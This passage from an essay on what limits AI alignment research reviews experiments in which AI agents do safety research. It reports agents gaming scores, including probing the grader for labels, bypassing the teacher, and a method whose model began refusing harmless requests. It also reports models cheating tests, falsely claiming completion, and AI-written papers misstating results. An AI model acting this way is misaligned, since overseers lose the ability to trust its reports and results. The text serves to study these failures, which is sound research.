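In geology, the idea came first. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists rejected this, partly because he could not explain what moved them. After the Second World War, navies paid for detailed surveys of the ocean floor to help them detect submarines. The surveys revealed magnetic stripes in the rock, which Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained in 1963 as the result of new sea floor spreading outwards. Lawrence Morley had independently reached the same explanation, but two journals had rejected his paper. By the end of the 1960s, most geologists accepted that the continents move.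 Geology was already an established science, so this was not its first paradigm in the strictest sense. Still, geologists had the central idea for 50 years and could not tell that it was right until there was money for better instruments.

### Whether more researchers would add little

Even if most researchers work on the wrong problems, a larger field could still make more progress. Suppose 60 of the 600 technical researchers McAleese counted are working on the central difficulty, and each has one chance in 1,000 of finding the missing concept in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 5.8% a year. Doubling the whole field, with the same share working on the central difficulty, would raise it to 11.3%. Moving another 60 existing researchers to the problem would have the same effect. The argument is therefore a better reason to redirect researchers than to avoid adding them.

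Soares's own view supports the same conclusion. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he denies that alignment is extraordinarily difficult in purely technical terms, and blames much of his pessimism on how few people work on the parts that matter. More researchers would then help a great deal if they worked on those parts. They would add little only if growth drew people away from the central problem, or if the field could not recognise the right answer once someone found it. Yudkowsky believes the field could not recognise it, and Wegener's case shows that a field can fail in this way.

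The argument is hard to disprove because its supporters can call any problem that ordinary research solves an easy one. They could make it easier to test by naming in advance a result that ordinary research should fail to achieve. For instance, they might predict that methods developed on one generation of AI models will break on the next. Suppose a method has a 20% chance of breaking if the argument is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts with 50% confidence in the argument should raise it to 80% if the method breaks, but lower it only to 46% if the method survives. A long series of survivals would be stronger evidence against the argument, but it would not surprise those who expect the failure only when AI surpasses its overseers.

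## Experiments in which AI systems do the research

AI agents are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own. An experimenter can start fresh copies of one model and change how many there are, which ideas they begin with or how much computing power they can use, while keeping everything else the same. A human team cannot repeat a problem under such controlled conditions because it would remember what it learned the first time. These experiments are the closest thing AI safety has to a controlled test of what drives its progress. However, the results apply directly only to AI agents, and most of the experiments need a problem on which a computer can score every attempt.

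### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. A strong model, the student, learns from labels supplied by a weaker teacher, which are often wrong. The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

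The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. For example, a teacher accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 80% give a PGR of 0.75.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two small open models pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, including the computing power for their experiments.

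The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. Two people working 12 hours a day for a week would have put in only 168 hours. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had working code for the old ones from the start. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them learn from the test itself.

Tests on other data gave a better idea of what the agents had achieved. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still twice the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

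Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method uses the strong model's own predictions to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, then corrects them. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. The model's predictions on the new data were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them. They concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

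The experiment also varied the agents' starting ideas. In the main run, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Another nine agents received no direction. They soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score, but the agents with directions reached 0.97. The experiment had only one team of each kind, so part of the difference could be luck.

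### Thirty human ideas and ten alignment failures

A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It set agents to work on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

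The score for a method starts with the share of the gap it closes on each of three to five benchmarks, where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is a perfect result. Chen and colleagues then took the geometric mean of these shares:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 40%. Agents therefore can't score well by succeeding on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

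For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had published on at least one of the ten problems and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers could not test or revise their proposals. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Under this scoring rule, neglecting a single benchmark is enough to ruin a good idea, and one trial run might have revealed the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between people and agents. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine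 them.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the highest score would typically be about eight points too high, compared with about three points for the best of four human ideas. But luck can't explain the whole improvement. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten problems, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

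The agents' lead looks larger against the average human proposal than against the best one. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. It also reports that the best agent method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That proposal must therefore have closed more than 60% of the gap, which is fairly close to the agents' result even though the idea was untested.

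Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for its experiments. At the researchers' rate, the $18,000 spent in April would have paid for 120 hours of work, or about seven to eight working days for two people.

However, the gains from extra attempts soon shrank. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run. That is close to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, under which the first quarter of 150 attempts would produce 72% of the gain. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, trying to fix ten failures together. They found their best method more than three days before the end, and none of the 112 later attempts improved on it.

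### What the agents took from earlier research

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from one human idea each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could abandon it later if something else worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

Human ideas may still have been useful, because every team could read a survey of the published research that other agents wrote before each run. The experiment therefore tested whether a new suggestion from an experienced person adds anything to the existing literature. The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

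Two further experiments on sycophancy suggest how much existing ideas helped the agents. Agents without internet access closed 29.4% of the gap when they had the survey and 20.7% when they did not. Stopping the agents from reading one another's results lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and scores varied more between repeated runs than between these conditions, so the results are only suggestive.

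Restricting which techniques the agents could use made a much larger difference.

| What the agents could use | Share of the sycophancy gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers from public data | 6.0% |
| Imitation of example answers from any allowed source | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself. Being allowed to use this one known technique raised the result about fourfold. The team that could imitate any examples proposed more methods than any other and still finished last. Its extra labour did not make up for the missing idea, as one would expect if ideas and labour are complements. Each row again comes from only one run, on one problem and one small model, but the gap is much wider than in the other experiments.

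On two problems, Chen and colleagues also restricted the agents to methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those found without the restriction. In an independent audit, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

### Why starting directions helped in only one study

Distinct directions seemed to help in the April study, while human ideas made no difference in the August study. In April, each agent on a team got its own vague direction. In the main August comparison, all five agents got the same detailed proposal, which did not encourage them to try different approaches. Detailed ideas had also done badly in April. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large set of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress, partly because they spent time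 on plans they would have dropped after seeing early results.

Chen and colleagues did run one test closer to April's, on jailbreaks. They compared teams with no human idea, teams whose members shared one, and teams whose five members each had a different one, with seven runs of each. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

They measured the variety of the agents' methods by entropy:

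H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of recent methods that belong to family i. Eight equally common families would give 3 bits. A team given five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for a team given a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, the value when 92% of methods belong to one family and the rest to another. In April, by contrast, the different directions kept the agents' methods varied for much longer.

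The difference between the two problems may also matter. The literature already contained good methods for resisting jailbreaks, so agents that converged on the favourite method lost little. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision worked poorly, so searching widely was more valuable there. The August agents were also a newer model and began with a survey of the field, which may have given them as much guidance as the vague directions gave the April agents. Nobody has varied these factors separately, and the April result might not repeat.

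On either explanation, a lack of detailed proposals from experienced researchers did not limit the agents. The directions that may have helped in April would take a person minutes to write. This conclusion applies to well-defined problems with existing research to draw on, and neither study tested whether people could help by suggesting a different problem.

### Choosing experiments and using computing power

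*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower part of research taste, how well a model chooses experiments after someone else has set the problem. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out. Every model gets the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill have little effect on the result. The test has eight AI development tasks, such as choosing training data, and at least one concerns safety. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

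Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needs for a given score / computing time the model needs for the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of time used, have doubled only about every 15 months, so models have mainly become faster at reaching good results.

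On this measure, better choices of experiments can replace computing power, at least within the range tested, which is some evidence on the question Whitfill and Wu could not settle with company data. A more direct test made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It was then about 1.4 times as efficient with computing power, and the total cost rose by 53%. But the interval for that ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

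An AI judge examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts did not invent anything either, since 20% of their submissions followed known recipes, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. The tasks may not have required inventions, or 40 hours may have been too little time. TasteVal also does not test the choice of which problem to work on, which may be the most important part of research taste.

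A test from May 2026 changed the computing power instead of the researcher. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three commercial agents write 117 computer science papers on 13 topics. They then repeated the eight topics that needed graphics chips, using OpenAI's Codex agent and much faster chips. The new papers had an average review score of 4.26 out of 10, compared with 4.51 on the slower chips. With 24 papers in each group, the drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign that faster chips helped.

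The agent's weakness was in designing experiments. About 41% of all Codex papers rested on too little evidence, such as a single small dataset or one run of a process that varies by chance. Faster chips would not have fixed this, because the agent had not planned the missing experiments. It dated from early 2026 and ran GPT-5.4, and newer models seem to use computing power better. In TasteVal, 43% of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 improved in the last quarter of their computing time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Computing power may therefore limit research more as the researchers using it become more skilled. The Superalignment team, for example, was highly skilled and said it lacked computing power.

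### Good tests as the scarce input

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. If agents can try hundreds of methods cheaply, the value of the result depends on whether the score measures the right thing.

Chen and colleagues' experiments support this. When they scored a team on just one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. They then gave three teams of eight agents a different jailbreak benchmark each. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but hardly any of the gain carried over to benchmarks it had not seen.

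A missing test can be just as harmful. In the week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method earned 48 points, more than twice as many as the eventual winner. Chen and colleagues rejected it because the model had started refusing harmless requests, a trick they had anticipated and put a check in place for. The April researchers predicted none of the tricks their agents found. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

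Even without cheating, higher scores can also stop reflecting safer behaviour. Chen and colleagues checked a few methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Moving from the middle of the ranking to the top apparently brought no further improvement that the audit could detect. But the audit covered only four methods on each of two problems, so it could have missed small gains.

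AI-written papers present the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts, and it rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as typical human submissions to a leading conference. When other AI reviewers could also see the code and data, the average score fell by 0.85 points. Human inspectors found that 31% of Claude Code's papers, and 77% of those by another agent, Kimi Code, reported results or methods that did not match the underlying work. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

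Anthropic's best evidence that agents could be useful for work on its own products has a similar weakness. The company had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, while Anthropic had trained the released model for many other purposes too. The early version had also received some safety training before Sonnet started.

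Tests may not remain scarce if agents can build them. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, and in nearly every attempt the models made their own tests. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The older Claude Opus 4.5 often made tests that predicted the real score poorly, while Opus 5.0 looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. So models can already do part of this work, though it may make them less efficient. Wen and colleagues also say they can still check the agents' solutions in much less time than it would take to invent them.

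Other sciences may face a similar shift. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test twelve. If AI doubles its ideas to twenty, it tests only two more a month than before, and its backlog grows by eight a month.

Unlike laboratory science, AI safety has many tests that take minutes on one chip. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and testing for those failures would be slow and expensive.

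### Research that nobody can grade

Much alignment research has no score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task fuzzy if it has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because training an AI system on human approval would then teach it to make convincing mistakes.

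One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a more capable one. Nobody can safely find out by letting a possibly dangerous system act freely, so researchers rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. Another task is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of whether a system is safe to use. This estimate can be badly wrong even if no single paper contains an error. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1%. But if all ten share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and the papers provide no evidence if it is false, the chance is about 5%, which is 50 times higher.

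Human researchers also make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse in automated research, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and produce more work than people can check. Training also removes only the errors that reviewers notice. In most sciences, later experiments correct earlier mistakes, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company had released a dangerous system.

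On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. People caught these cases, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure whether AI-written safety research contains more hidden errors than human research, so that part of their argument is a prediction. They suggest testing it by having one team plant errors in a set of papers while another team, with help from AI, tries to find them.

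If they are right, the two Anthropic studies cover the part of alignment that is easiest to automate. Agents could free people to work on the rest, which is one reason Wen and colleagues give for building them. But research that makes AI more capable usually has clearer scores, so automation may speed it up more than it speeds up safety research.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows what AI can contribute when checking is completely reliable. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge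 guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the result the next day.

This is much stronger evidence that AI can supply ideas than anything in TasteVal. Generations of mathematicians had looked for a proof, so the problem had not lacked labour or interest. The result also weakens the view that progress on a deep problem requires an exceptional person to have the insight alone. Alpöge's guidance still mattered, and the public account does not show how far Claude would have got without it.

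The proof is about 17 million lines of code long. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true before they understand why. People can sometimes understand an AI system's proof later. An AI system proved a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, earlier in the autumn, and human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

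An unreadable proof would matter less for AI safety if it guaranteed the right thing. A computer can check each step, but Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to check what the formal theorem states. This was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had agreed on the statement since the nineteenth century. There is no agreed formal statement of what it would mean for an advanced AI system to be safe. Groups such as Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute would have to find useful definitions before AI could help them with the proofs in the same way.
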